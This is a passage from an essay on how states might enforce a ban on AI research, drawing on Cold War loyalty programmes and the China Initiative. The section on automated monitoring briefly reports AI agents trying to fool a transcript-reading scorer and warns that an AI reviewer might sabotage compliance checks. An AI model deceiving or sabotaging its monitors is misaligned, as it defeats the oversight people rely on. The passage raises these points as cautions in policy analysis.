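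The principle of last resort is a reason to check code and chip use before reading anyone's messages. Under right intention, managers may not search the records for union organisers or people who talk to journalists. On authority, Bellaby distrusts politicians and secret courts, and proposes independent experts who review operations as they happen and can publish abuses. In judging proportionality, the regulator must count every harm, including a more cautious and less honest workplace, but only the benefits that serve the just cause, which would exclude a rise in productivity.

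Monitoring code and experiments could meet all six criteria. Reading everyone's private messages would probably fail two of them, last resort and proportionality, unless the milder checks had already missed serious violations.

### One academic and a tip

Now suppose Akers works at a university. A former student tells the police that Akers is running forbidden experiments at home on a few borrowed chips, and the police want to tap his phone and read his email for three months.

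The tip is a reason to look at Akers, but it may be a mistake or a grudge. Bellaby recommends starting with methods that do little harm, then either moving to harsher ones or dropping the case, depending on what they reveal. He calls this a ladder of escalation. According to *Review of The Ethics of Intelligence*, which discusses his earlier book, the ladder has six rungs, from harms such as betrayal and distrust up to mutilation and death. The police could begin by asking the student what she saw, then check Akers's publications and any record of who owns the chips. A short wiretap may be justified if these support the tip, but otherwise the police should drop the case.

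Miller (2021), in *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis*, argues that gathering intelligence should come first, rather than being a last resort like war. Miller is right that the police should investigate Akers before arresting him, but this does not show that they should tap his phone before checking who owns the chips.

A short delay would also do little harm, since Scher expects lone academics to make slow progress, if any. The case would be different if the student had credible evidence that Akers had stolen a frontier company's model and planned to publish it the next day. The police need some reason to think that Akers himself could add to the overall risk from AI, however high that risk is.

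A tap on a researcher's phone would also record his wife, his students and his doctor, none of whom is a suspect. The police should delete those conversations unless they bear on the case, and should count the intrusion as a harm even if they delete them.

### Can automated monitoring protect privacy?

Software might find violations without showing anyone the rest of the researchers' work. Scher would use AI systems to search a company's code. These systems could also read experiment logs and research documents, and report only findings that matter for compliance, such as a forbidden training algorithm. Airports similarly scan every bag, but staff open only those that look suspicious.

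Cryptography can sometimes limit how much data a search exposes. Police may want to know which phones were near several crime scenes, which normally means collecting the number of every phone at each one. Aaron Segal, Joan Feigenbaum and Bryan Ford developed a method that compares encrypted lists of these numbers and reveals only those that appear on every list. Recognising forbidden research is harder than matching phone numbers, though, because it takes judgement.

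Automated review would address part of the objection, since no inspector would learn about Akers's job search or his wife's illness. But it might not make him freer to explore ideas. He would still know that a machine was scanning his notes, and he might not know what would trigger a report. If violators were rare, most of the people the machine reported would be innocent, and inspectors would then read their files.

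Officials could also change what the software searches for, such as from training algorithms to criticism of the government, without installing anything new. Nielsen proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people's liberties, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious room for improvement, but he has not worked out how to build a better system.

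The reviewing software also has to work. Scher warns that people might trick an AI reviewer or the reviewer might sabotage the checks, and that inspectors would struggle to confirm that every required review took place. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer they believed would read their transcripts, so research agents might well try to fool a reviewer too.

Automated review is easiest to justify in a laboratory, where the software can be limited to code and experiments and staff can keep personal matters off the system. The software would have to read family messages or listen to conversations to find forbidden research in someone's home, even if it reported almost none of what it read or heard. A state that uses such software should therefore confine it to work systems and publish every change to the list of what it reports.

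## What did Cold War loyalty programmes do to scientists?

In 1947 the United States began checking the loyalty of all civilian government employees, and it ran similar checks on the staff of private companies that did secret work. Under these *loyalty-security programmes*, people could lose their jobs without a criminal conviction if officials suspected them of disloyalty or thought them unreliable. Many of these people were scientists and engineers, so the programmes are unusually direct evidence of how a democratic government treats experts it considers dangerous in a time of fear.

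### How the screening worked

President Harry Truman ordered the first programme four months after the Republicans won control of Congress, partly by warning of communists in government. *Executive Order 9835*, reproduced by the Truman Library, required investigators to check every new employee against the files of the FBI, military intelligence, the local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities. They also consulted schools and former employers. Each agency sent a list of its existing staff to the FBI, which compared the names with its own records. If the first check on an applicant turned up anything "derogatory", agents carried out a full field investigation.

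An employee accused of disloyalty received written charges and could have a hearing before at least three officials from her own agency. She could bring a lawyer and witnesses. But the agency decided how much detail it could safely put in the charges, and it could suspend her while the case was pending. The FBI could keep an informant's name even from the agency, as long as it told the agency enough about the informant to judge the information. An employee might have to answer a claim that she had attended a Communist meeting in 1938 without knowing who had made it or whether that person held a grudge.

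Boards could treat "sympathetic association" with any group the attorney general had listed as subversive as evidence of disloyalty, as well as spying and sabotage. According to *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism* (Handler, 2026), the order gave the attorney general no criteria for this list, and the groups on it could not formally challenge their inclusion.

An employee who lost their case could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board. Handler argues that the board at first protected employees more than the order required. It told agencies that membership of most listed groups did not in itself prove disloyalty, let agencies question FBI agents about informants' reliability, and ruled that employees could learn the names of people they had allegedly associated with. Employees still could not question the confidential informants.

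Scientists who handled nuclear secrets also needed a clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the FBI had to report on each person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the commission had to decide that giving them access would not endanger national security. This applied to university researchers and company engineers as well as officials. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) quotes a 1956 report by New York lawyers that put the number of people covered by the commission's programme at about 80,000. Another programme covered nearly 3 million employees of defence contractors, and a third covered about 800,000 seamen and dockworkers.

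### From reasonable grounds to reasonable doubt

The standard for dismissing a federal employee changed twice in six years.

| Order | When an agency could remove someone | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 9835 (1947) | There were reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal | Agency head, after advice from the Loyalty Review Board |
| 10241 (1951) | There was a reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty | The same |
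| 10450 (1953) | Employing the person was not "clearly consistent" with national security | Agency head |

The board's first chairman, Seth Richardson, initially thought employees had to prove their loyalty beyond reasonable doubt. A colleague pointed out that the drafters had meant to make dismissal harder than it had been during the war. The board then settled on a balance of probabilities, so an agency had to show that disloyalty was more likely than not.

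In April 1951, Truman's *Amending Executive Order No. 9835* (1951) replaced this standard with "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved". The phrase comes from criminal law, where a reasonable doubt protects the defendant, but under the new rule it was grounds for dismissing an employee. Suppose the evidence made it 80% likely that a physicist was loyal. He would have kept his post in 1950 but could have lost it in 1952, because most people would call a one in five chance of disloyalty a reasonable doubt.

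The change came from Richardson's successor, Hiram Bingham, who told the board that the old rule kept it from reaching a few very dangerous people. Methods of detecting spies had not improved in the meantime, but members of Congress had been attacking the board for removing so few people. The State Department in particular had not found a single employee disloyal.

Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) abolished the Loyalty Review Board and required agencies to consider more than loyalty, including heavy drinking, serious mental illness, "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose a person to blackmail. Agencies also had to review earlier cases that had led to a full investigation, and decide them again if the old standard had been more lenient. Who Built America?'s *Executive Order 10450* reproduces an amended version, which added refusal to testify before Congress on grounds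 of self-incrimination. In 1957 the Army Map Service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny because he was gay, though he had not leaked anything, and he never worked as an astronomer again.

### How many people lost their jobs, and how many were spies?

The counts cover different periods and groups, so they do not match.

| Source | People or checks covered | Resigned or withdrew | Dismissed or found disloyal |
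|---|---|---|---|
| Risen, Truman's programme | 4.76 million checks | 6,828 | 560 |
| Handler, cases before agency boards, 1948–53 | 13,086 cases | 2,162 | 210 |
| Truman Library, 1947–56 | Over 5 million workers | About 12,000 | About 2,700 |

The first row comes from Risen (2025), in *What Happened the Last Time a President Purged the Bureaucracy*, and the last from the Truman Library's *Truman’s Loyalty Program*. In Risen's figures, agencies dismissed about one person for every 8,500 checks, but about twelve resigned or withdrew an application for each person dismissed. Some of these people may have had something to hide, while others may have refused to defend their friendships before a board. Nobody can tell how many belonged to each group.

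Risen reports that Truman's programme never discovered a spy. Agencies dismissed another 1,456 people in the four months after Eisenhower's order, and investigators found no espionage among them either. But the programmes were also looking for disloyalty, and some of those who lost their jobs had belonged to the Communist Party, so not all of them were necessarily loyal. The programmes may also have missed spies. The Loyalty Review Board cleared William Remington, a government economist whom a jury later convicted of perjury for denying that he had given information to a Soviet courier.

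Some employees came under suspicion through simple errors. Time's *Some Were Disloyal*, an early report on the programme, mentions 44 who were suspected because they had the same names as other people. Employees won 181 and lost 234 of the appeals that the Loyalty Review Board decided. Their success rate fell from 57% in 1950 to 18% in 1953, though it was above half in 1952.

Later totals also need careful reading. By 1955 the Civil Service Commission had reported that 8,008 "security risks" had left federal jobs, but 5,912 of these cases did not involve loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. Handler writes that the Eisenhower administration publicly exaggerated the number of loyalty dismissals.

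Handler credits the early board's rules with keeping dismissals low, but an employee could suffer badly without losing his job. The lawyer Lloyd Garrison had recently defended J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known scientist to be investigated. He wrote in 1955 that even a man who came through an investigation "with flying colors" was deeply damaged for a long time, perhaps forever.

### Robert Oppenheimer

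J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Before the war he had given money to left-wing causes, and his wife, his brother and a former fiancée had been Communists. During the war a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report the approach and then lied to security officers about it.

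The Atomic Energy Commission knew all this when it cleared him in 1947. Two years later he chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and he made powerful enemies. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to end his access to secret information. The commission's letter of charges, which Atomic Archive's *The Oppenheimer Affair* dates to 23 December, listed the old associations again and added his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

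Oppenheimer asked for a hearing, which opened in April 1954 before a three-member board and was officially an inquiry, not a trial. The board had spent the previous week reading his FBI file with the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, but Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw it. Lloyd Garrison, his lead lawyer, had no security clearance, so he had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. Robb surprised Oppenheimer with transcripts of wartime interviews that the defence had not been allowed to read. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's phone and passing reports of his conversations with his lawyers to the commission.

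The board found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission's general manager then sent the commissioners a memorandum that recast the case against him, and Oppenheimer had no chance to answer it. The commissioners voted four to one against him on 29 June. One of the four was the chairman, Lewis Strauss, who had helped bring the case. The majority dropped the hydrogen bomb charge and relied on Oppenheimer's associations and "fundamental defects" in his character.

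Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier was a legitimate concern, and a fair board might have refused him a clearance because of it. But the decision protected very little and is hard to call necessary, because his clearance was due to expire the next day with his consulting contract. Until then, the commission could have stopped asking for his advice, as the physicist Isidor Rabi told the hearing.

In December 2022 the Department of Energy, the commission's successor, vacated the decision against Oppenheimer, 55 years after his death. Jennifer Granholm, then energy secretary, said in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) that the process was flawed and had broken the commission's own regulations. Oppenheimer had a prominent lawyer and Nobel laureates to speak for him, which a junior engineer facing the same accusations would probably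 have lacked.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources) came to the United States from China in 1935. He was on the founding team of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), according to GALCIT's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*. According to an essay from Seton Hall University, he advised the American military on rockets and applied for citizenship in 1949.

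In 1950 the FBI accused Qian of having been a Communist, because of friends he had made at Caltech in the 1930s. One was Sidney Weinbaum, who later worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. According to Terrall's *Sidney Weinbaum Oral History Interview* (1985), a court sentenced Weinbaum to four years in prison for perjury about his alleged party membership. Qian denied the accusation against him. *Early Cold War*, an online exhibition, notes evidence that Qian attended some Communist gatherings but calls his political allegiance at the time a mystery.

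The government took away Qian's security clearance, so he decided to return to China. Immigration officers arrested him as he was about to leave and held him for two weeks, according to *Dr. Tsien of Red China*, a memoir chapter by his mentor Theodore von Kármán. In 1951 immigration officials ruled that the United States could deport him as a former Communist, while other officials forbade him to leave because of what he knew. The Linda Hall Library describes the next five years as effectively house arrest, though he could still teach. In September 1955 the United States let him leave in exchange for 11 American prisoners in China.

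Qian then led China's missile programme, and Aftergood (2008), in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret*, calls him its architect. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that Qian had taken Titan missile technology to China, but Aftergood points out that the first Titan contract dates from October 1955, after Qian had left the United States.

Officials had a reason for holding Qian, since his secret knowledge would go out of date. But China needed his general ability to design rockets and train engineers, which would last. The United States either drove away one of its best rocket scientists, if he was loyal, or delayed a disloyal one for five years and then let an adversary have him. China might have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied missiles and designs in the late 1950s, and he might have gone home anyway. Still, the measures seem to have done the United States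 far more harm than good.

### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The programmes responded to a real danger. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* notes that Klaus Fuchs and other scientists on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, gave the Soviet Union information that helped it build its own by 1949. Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with a British team, and Theodore Hall, an American who started work there at 18, separately told Soviet contacts about the design of the plutonium bomb.

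American codebreakers exposed them both. In a secret project later known as Venona, they were reading old Soviet cables, which they could do because the Soviets had used some pages of a single-use code twice. In 1949 they decoded part of a message based on a wartime report by Fuchs. The FBI alerted British intelligence, and Fuchs confessed to a British interrogator in January 1950. A court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

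Another decoded cable identified Hall. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing, and prosecutors could not use the cable in court without revealing that the United States had broken the code. They never charged him. Hall moved to Britain and worked as a biophysicist at Cambridge, and the public did not learn what he had done until the mid-1990s.

Both investigations worked back from evidence of a particular leak to someone who could have caused it. Screening instead checked millions of people for warning signs, most of which had innocent explanations. Because there were so few spies to find, it was bound to flag mostly innocent people.

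However, targeted investigation came too late to protect the bomb's design. Investigators relied on a Soviet mistake to identify Fuchs and Hall, years after the two had passed the design on, and Hall went unpunished. Screening can in principle keep a spy away from secrets in the first place. It might have stopped Fuchs, who had joined the German Communist Party in 1932. British intelligence had a report about his politics but let him work on the bomb anyway, and the Americans relied on British vetting. Screening would have been less likely to catch Hall, who was barely an adult. And a rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs for his associations might well have excluded Oppenheimer, whom the Manhattan Project needed much more.

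Defenders also argued that the programmes deterred spying. Soviet intelligence lost most of its American sources in the late 1940s, but defectors had exposed many of them in 1945, before Truman's programme began. Screening may have made it harder to recruit replacements. As Risen notes, it probably also deterred able people who had no intention of spying from applying for government jobs. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

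### What the courts corrected

Courts hardly interfered at first. In 1950 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Dorothy Bailey, a civil servant, and ruled that she had no constitutional right to a hearing. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1951, which left the ruling in place.

The Supreme Court began to limit the programmes in *Peters v. Hobby* (1955). John Peters, a Yale professor of medicine, advised the federal health service. His agency's board cleared him twice, but the Loyalty Review Board reopened the case on its own initiative and found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty. It used informants whom Peters could not identify, including some whose identities the board itself did not know. The court held that Truman's order let the Loyalty Review Board review only decisions against employees, so it could not overturn a decision in Peters's favour.

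John Phelps of the Federation of American Scientists told senators that anyone disloyal could do some damage, even a postman who failed to deliver the mail. On that reasoning, a government would have to screen everybody. The US Supreme Court set a narrower limit in *Cole v. Young* (1956). Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector, had lost his job over alleged Communist associations under a 1950 law that let agencies dismiss people summarily for the sake of national security. The court ruled that the law covered only jobs that affected national security.

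The Supreme Court considered the use of secret informants again in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and a senior manager at a defence contractor. The navy withdrew his clearance in 1953, largely because of the politics of his former wife and of people he had met through her, and his employer could not keep him. His pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400 as a draughtsman. The court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised a system that took away a person's profession without letting him confront and cross-examine his accusers. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees a right to cross-examine, with exceptions for some confidential informants.

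*United States v. Robel* (1967) went further because the court relied on the Constitution. Eugene Robel, a Communist, had worked for years as a machinist at a Seattle shipyard, apparently without incident. A 1950 law made it a crime for him to stay once the government had designated the yard a defence facility. The court held that this part of the law violated the First Amendment right of association because it covered even passive party members and non-sensitive jobs. Congress could still keep dangerous people out of sensitive posts, but only with a narrower law.

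Peters, Cole and Greene won because officials had exceeded their powers, so a legislature could in principle have explicitly authorised the same actions. Handler argues that such rulings still did lasting good by helping to establish that agencies must follow their own rules and give reasons for dismissals. But Greene waited six years for his ruling, and a researcher in a fast-moving field who waited that long could find her expertise out of date even if she won.

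### Belief, conduct and AI research

The most important difference between the loyalty programmes and a ban on AI research is that loyalty boards judged people on what they believed and whom they knew, while a ban would apply to what they did. Computer logs can help to establish whether Ruth Pell ran a forbidden experiment, but Peters had no comparable record to prove his loyalty. An AI law therefore need not repeat the programmes' worst injustice.

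Restrictions on AI developers could still come to depend on belief and association. The British draft would let a minister order someone to stop work because they were "likely" to break the law. To predict what a researcher will do, officials may look at her friends, her former colleagues or an essay in which she called for faster progress. Vetting carries a similar risk because officials judge character instead of experiments. Legislators could reduce this risk by listing the facts that officials may consider and excluding lawful opinions. *Cole* and *Robel* also suggest limiting vetting to people whose posts would let them do serious damage. At an AI company this would include staff who can copy a frontier model's weights, since someone who stole them would resemble Fuchs more than Pell.

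Oppenheimer's case is a warning that if a government withdraws clearances from scientists who give unwelcome advice, others will learn to keep quiet. A government needs scientists who will tell it when a danger is greater or smaller than it thinks. With AI, officials who favour a ban might remove people who doubt the danger, and officials who want to win a race might remove people who warn about it.

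Qian's case is only partly comparable to a ban on AI research. The United States wanted to keep missile research from its rivals, not to stop it. If one country bans some AI research and drives out the researchers who do it, they may continue elsewhere, as Qian did, unless other countries enforce the same ban.

The pressure to lower the standard could easily recur. Congress took a small number of dismissals as proof that the Loyalty Review Board was lax, though there may have been few disloyal employees to find. An AI regulator that found few violators could face the same accusation. It could defend itself by planting dummy violations, such as a fake record of a forbidden experiment in a company's files, and publishing how many its inspectors found. That would measure how well it detects violations without rewarding it for accusing people.

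The officials who ran the loyalty programmes also believed that the stakes were enormous, since a spy could help an enemy prepare for nuclear war. They were right, but the high stakes did not make an anonymous report about a 1938 meeting more reliable. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has good reason to want inspectors to act quickly on evidence of a forbidden training run, but not to treat a researcher's friendships as such evidence.

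## What did the China Initiative do to researchers?

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022. Unlike the Cold War loyalty boards, its prosecutors had to prove crimes in court, but they looked for those crimes among people with ties to China. In many of the university cases, the alleged crime was leaving something off a form.

### From trade secrets to grant applications

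Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the initiative in November 2018 to counter hacking, economic espionage and trade secret theft. CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out* quotes him as saying that Chinese espionage now threatened research labs and universities as well as defence and intelligence agencies.

University researchers publish most of what they discover, so they have fewer secrets to steal than companies do. Prosecutors increasingly charged them with fraud or false statements rather than with stealing secrets. On this theory, a professor who applied for a federal grant without mentioning a post at a Chinese university had obtained the money dishonestly, even if she did the research she had promised. Reporters at MIT Technology Review, who built the most complete public dataset of China Initiative cases, found no such "research integrity"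 cases among those announced in 2018. By 2020, research integrity cases made up 16 of the 31 new cases.

Former officials told CBS News that the aim was to deter academics from hiding ties that China could exploit. But people can be deterred from hiding ties only if they know they have to disclose them, and federal agencies had different and sometimes unclear rules about foreign ties.

The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case. At least 14 of the research cases began with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which in 2018 started asking universities about grant holders' foreign ties. Michael German, a former FBI agent, told the Los Angeles Times (*Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling*, 2021) that the FBI and prosecutors were under pressure to produce indictments.

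### How many people were charged and convicted?

The table gives MIT Technology Review's figures for December 2021. The Economic Espionage Act covers both ordinary theft of trade secrets and theft for a foreign government.

| What the reporters counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases | 77 |
| People charged | 148 |
| People charged who had Chinese heritage | 130, or 88% |
| Cases with a charge under the Economic Espionage Act | 19, or 25% |
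| Defendants convicted, including by guilty plea | About a quarter |

Many of the defendants who had not been convicted were abroad or awaiting trial, so the low conviction rate does not mean that three-quarters of the prosecutions had failed. The department published a list of examples rather than a full count. After the reporters asked about the list, the department removed 39 defendants, including some whose cases had collapsed. It preferred to cite the share of its economic espionage prosecutions that alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, which was about 80%. That figure measures allegations and depends partly on where prosecutors looked.

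Prosecutors had a poor record against academics. CBS News counted more than two dozen researchers charged, and the Los Angeles Times counted seven failed prosecutions by September 2021. In five cases, prosecutors had accused visiting scientists of hiding military service on their visa applications. Law360's *Overheated* reports that prosecutors dropped all five cases without explanation, and that internal documents showed some people in the FBI doubted that the scientists had broken the law.

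Two later failures, the cases against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, bring the total to at least nine. A judge threw out Tao's fraud convictions because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive anyone of property (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). In 2024 an appeals court overturned his remaining conviction, for making a false statement, because the statement could not have affected any funding decision. The counts may not cover exactly the same people, but they suggest that about a third of the researchers charged ended up without a conviction. In ordinary federal cases, courts dismiss charges against about 8% of defendants and acquit fewer than 1%.

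### Does the share of Chinese defendants show bias?

People with Chinese heritage are more likely to have Chinese employers and collaborators, so a programme about China would probably charge many of them even if officials were fair. The 88% figure therefore does not prove prejudice. Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who reviewed the initiative for three months, said he found no evidence of decisions based on racial prejudice, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*. APA Justice, which campaigns for Asian American researchers, disagreed.

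Investigating one group more than another can skew the results even if prosecutors charge people without prejudice. Suppose 5% of researchers leave out a foreign tie, whatever their ancestry, and investigators examine 1,000 people of Chinese heritage and 100 others. They will find 50 offenders in the first group and 5 in the second, so 91% of the offenders they find will have Chinese heritage.

An earlier study of the Economic Espionage Act, *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018), had the same difficulty. The share of defendants who were Chinese had roughly tripled since 2009, and Asian defendants were more likely than others to avoid an espionage conviction. Kim thought this might mean that prosecutors charged innocent Asian people more often, but could not rule out that Chinese Americans were committing three times as much espionage as before. A better test would be to take people who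 had left out the same information and see which of them prosecutors charged.

### Xiaoxing Xi, Anming Hu and Gang Chen

In May 2015, before the initiative began, armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, at home in front of his family. Prosecutors said he had emailed Chinese colleagues the design of a "pocket heater", a device for making superconducting films that an American company regarded as secret. He faced up to 80 years in prison. But the emails described different equipment. His lawyers obtained statements from experts, including one of the heater's inventors, and prosecutors dropped the case in September. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union, writing for the Committee of 100 (2021), cite it as an example of charges based on entirely incorrect facts. Xi lost his position as head of department and ran up large legal bills.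 In 2023 an appeals court let him continue a lawsuit against the government.

Anming Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee. An FBI agent suspected him of spying, partly because of a faulty machine translation of a Chinese document. The agent told the university that Hu had links to the Chinese military, and later admitted in court that this was false. Agents followed Hu and his son, a student, for almost two years and found no espionage. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with fraud instead, alleging that he had hidden a part-time post at a Beijing university from NASA, which is not allowed to fund joint work with China. The university dismissed him, and he spent more than a year under house arrest.

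The jury in Hu's trial could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. NASA had received the research it paid for, and the evidence did not show that Hu meant to deceive the agency. The university's guidance on the NASA restriction was confusing. Hu got his job back in 2022, two years after his arrest.

Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer and American citizen, had more powerful support. Agents arrested him at home in January 2021, in front of his wife and daughter, according to AAJA Voices' *It won't take long until it's my turn*. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) lists roles he allegedly failed to disclose, such as reviewing projects for China's national science foundation and advising a university in Shenzhen. Academics often do such work. The US attorney in Boston told reporters that the allegations were "not just about greed, but about loyalty to China", although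 none of the charges concerned loyalty. He also pointed to $19 million from the Shenzhen university, but MIT replied that the money funded a partnership with MIT and was not a payment to Chen.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen in January 2022, saying they could no longer meet their burden of proof. The Energy Department, which had funded him, had not expected him to disclose the activities at issue. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reports that Chen complained that prosecutors had failed to obtain this evidence and hand it over. MIT paid for his defence, but his research group dispersed, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. Chen called the 371 days "a living hell" for his family.

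Investigators could have discovered the main mistake in each case before making an arrest. A physicist could have explained Xi's emails, a competent translator could have read the document about Hu, and an official at the Energy Department could have said what Chen had to disclose. Hu's case also shows how an unproven suspicion can lead to a different charge. After two years of looking for a spy, agents had a detailed record of his life, and most people's paperwork would contain some error if examined that closely. Similarly, under an AI law with a duty to report, officials who suspected an engineer of forbidden research but could not prove it might prosecute her for an incomplete report.

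### The NIH investigations

Far more scientists lost their jobs through the NIH's administrative inquiries than through the courts. The journal *Science* counted 246 scientists whom the agency had named to their universities by 2023. Of these, 103 had lost their jobs, and more than a fifth could not apply for NIH money for up to four years. About 81% identified as Asian. Some had broken serious rules, such as secretly holding a second full-time post, but they had no trial at which to test the evidence. *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government action had created a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

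### Effects on other scientists

The best-known survey is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023) by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities answered questions about their work and plans.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Had considered leaving the United States | 61% |
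| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Wished to avoid federal grants, among those who had held one | 45% |

The survey shows that many scientists were afraid, but not what share of all Chinese American scientists were. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the initiative, distributed the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to respond. It is also hard to tell how much of the fear came from the initiative, because nobody had asked the same questions before 2018 and the survey took place during a pandemic in which many Asian Americans faced harassment. Respondents who considered leaving may not have left. Xie and colleagues found, from the affiliations on scientific papers, that more Chinese scientists were moving back to China, but that trend began before the initiative, and better salaries and laboratories in China probably contributed to it.

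*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) follows the research output of more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compares scientists who had worked with people in China with those who had worked with people in other countries. After the NIH investigations began, the output of those with collaborators in China fell relative to the other group's, especially when influential papers were given more weight. The drop was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on Chinese collaborators.

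The study's comparison group makes it stronger evidence about cause than the survey, because anything that affected all international research equally should cancel out. The larger drop in NIH-funded fields also suggests that the investigations were a cause. However, the study cannot separate their effect from that of the China Initiative, which began a few months later, or of new visa restrictions. China's strict border closures from 2020 may also have harmed American researchers with partners there more than the pandemic harmed those with partners elsewhere.

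Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the result. Two had lost NIH funding for several years as a direct result of the investigations. Most of the others also said the investigations had harmed their research, and the group was generally reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some officials would count that reluctance as a success, since the government wanted to limit how much sensitive knowledge reached China. But the scientists worked mostly in medicine and the life sciences, where the lost research might have benefited patients in both countries.

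### The thefts that did happen

Technology theft is a real problem. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the American think tank ITIF, describes a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. Some of the initiative's convictions fit this description. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft engine technology. You Xiaorong, a chemist, received 14 years for stealing the formulas for coatings inside drink cans.

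Some academics were guilty too. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher in Ohio, admitted lying about his Chinese ties while using about $4 million in NIH grants, and a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying to investigators about his Chinese ties and failing to report his income from them to the tax authorities. He later moved to a research post in Shenzhen. But a guilty plea does not always support the original accusation. Simon Ang, an engineer in Arkansas, pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts against him.

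H. Holden Thorp, editor of the *Science* journals, concluded in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the initiative had turned up too little illegal activity to justify the "heartache and expense". That judgement is fair for the university cases, but Xiaorong You's conviction shows that it is too harsh for the programme as a whole.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Prosecutors indicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, in March 2024, two years after the initiative ended. From May 2022 to April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he was also starting an AI company in China and told investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

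In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The maximum sentence for economic espionage is 15 years per count, compared with 10 for stealing trade secrets, because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors relied partly on his application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he promised to help China catch up in computing power.

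Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence merely suggested an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". The theft convictions stood. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

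*US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding. Ding was appealing his conviction at the time, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's case was much stronger than Hu's because it began with evidence that he had taken specific files. Similar records could help prove that someone had stolen a frontier model's weights. But upload records do not show why a person made the uploads, and the espionage charges failed on that point. An AI law that punished people for intending to create a superintelligence could face the same problem, even with a complete record of their experiments.

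### After the initiative

Olsen announced the end of the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. In remarks quoted by the Cato Institute, he said that national security had motivated the department's work, but that grouping cases under one name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" of bias. The department replaced the initiative with a broader strategy against threats from several states, including Russia and Iran. Dechert's *A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative’s “Death” May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* explains that prosecutors then shifted their focus from academics to espionage, technology theft and export control breaches.

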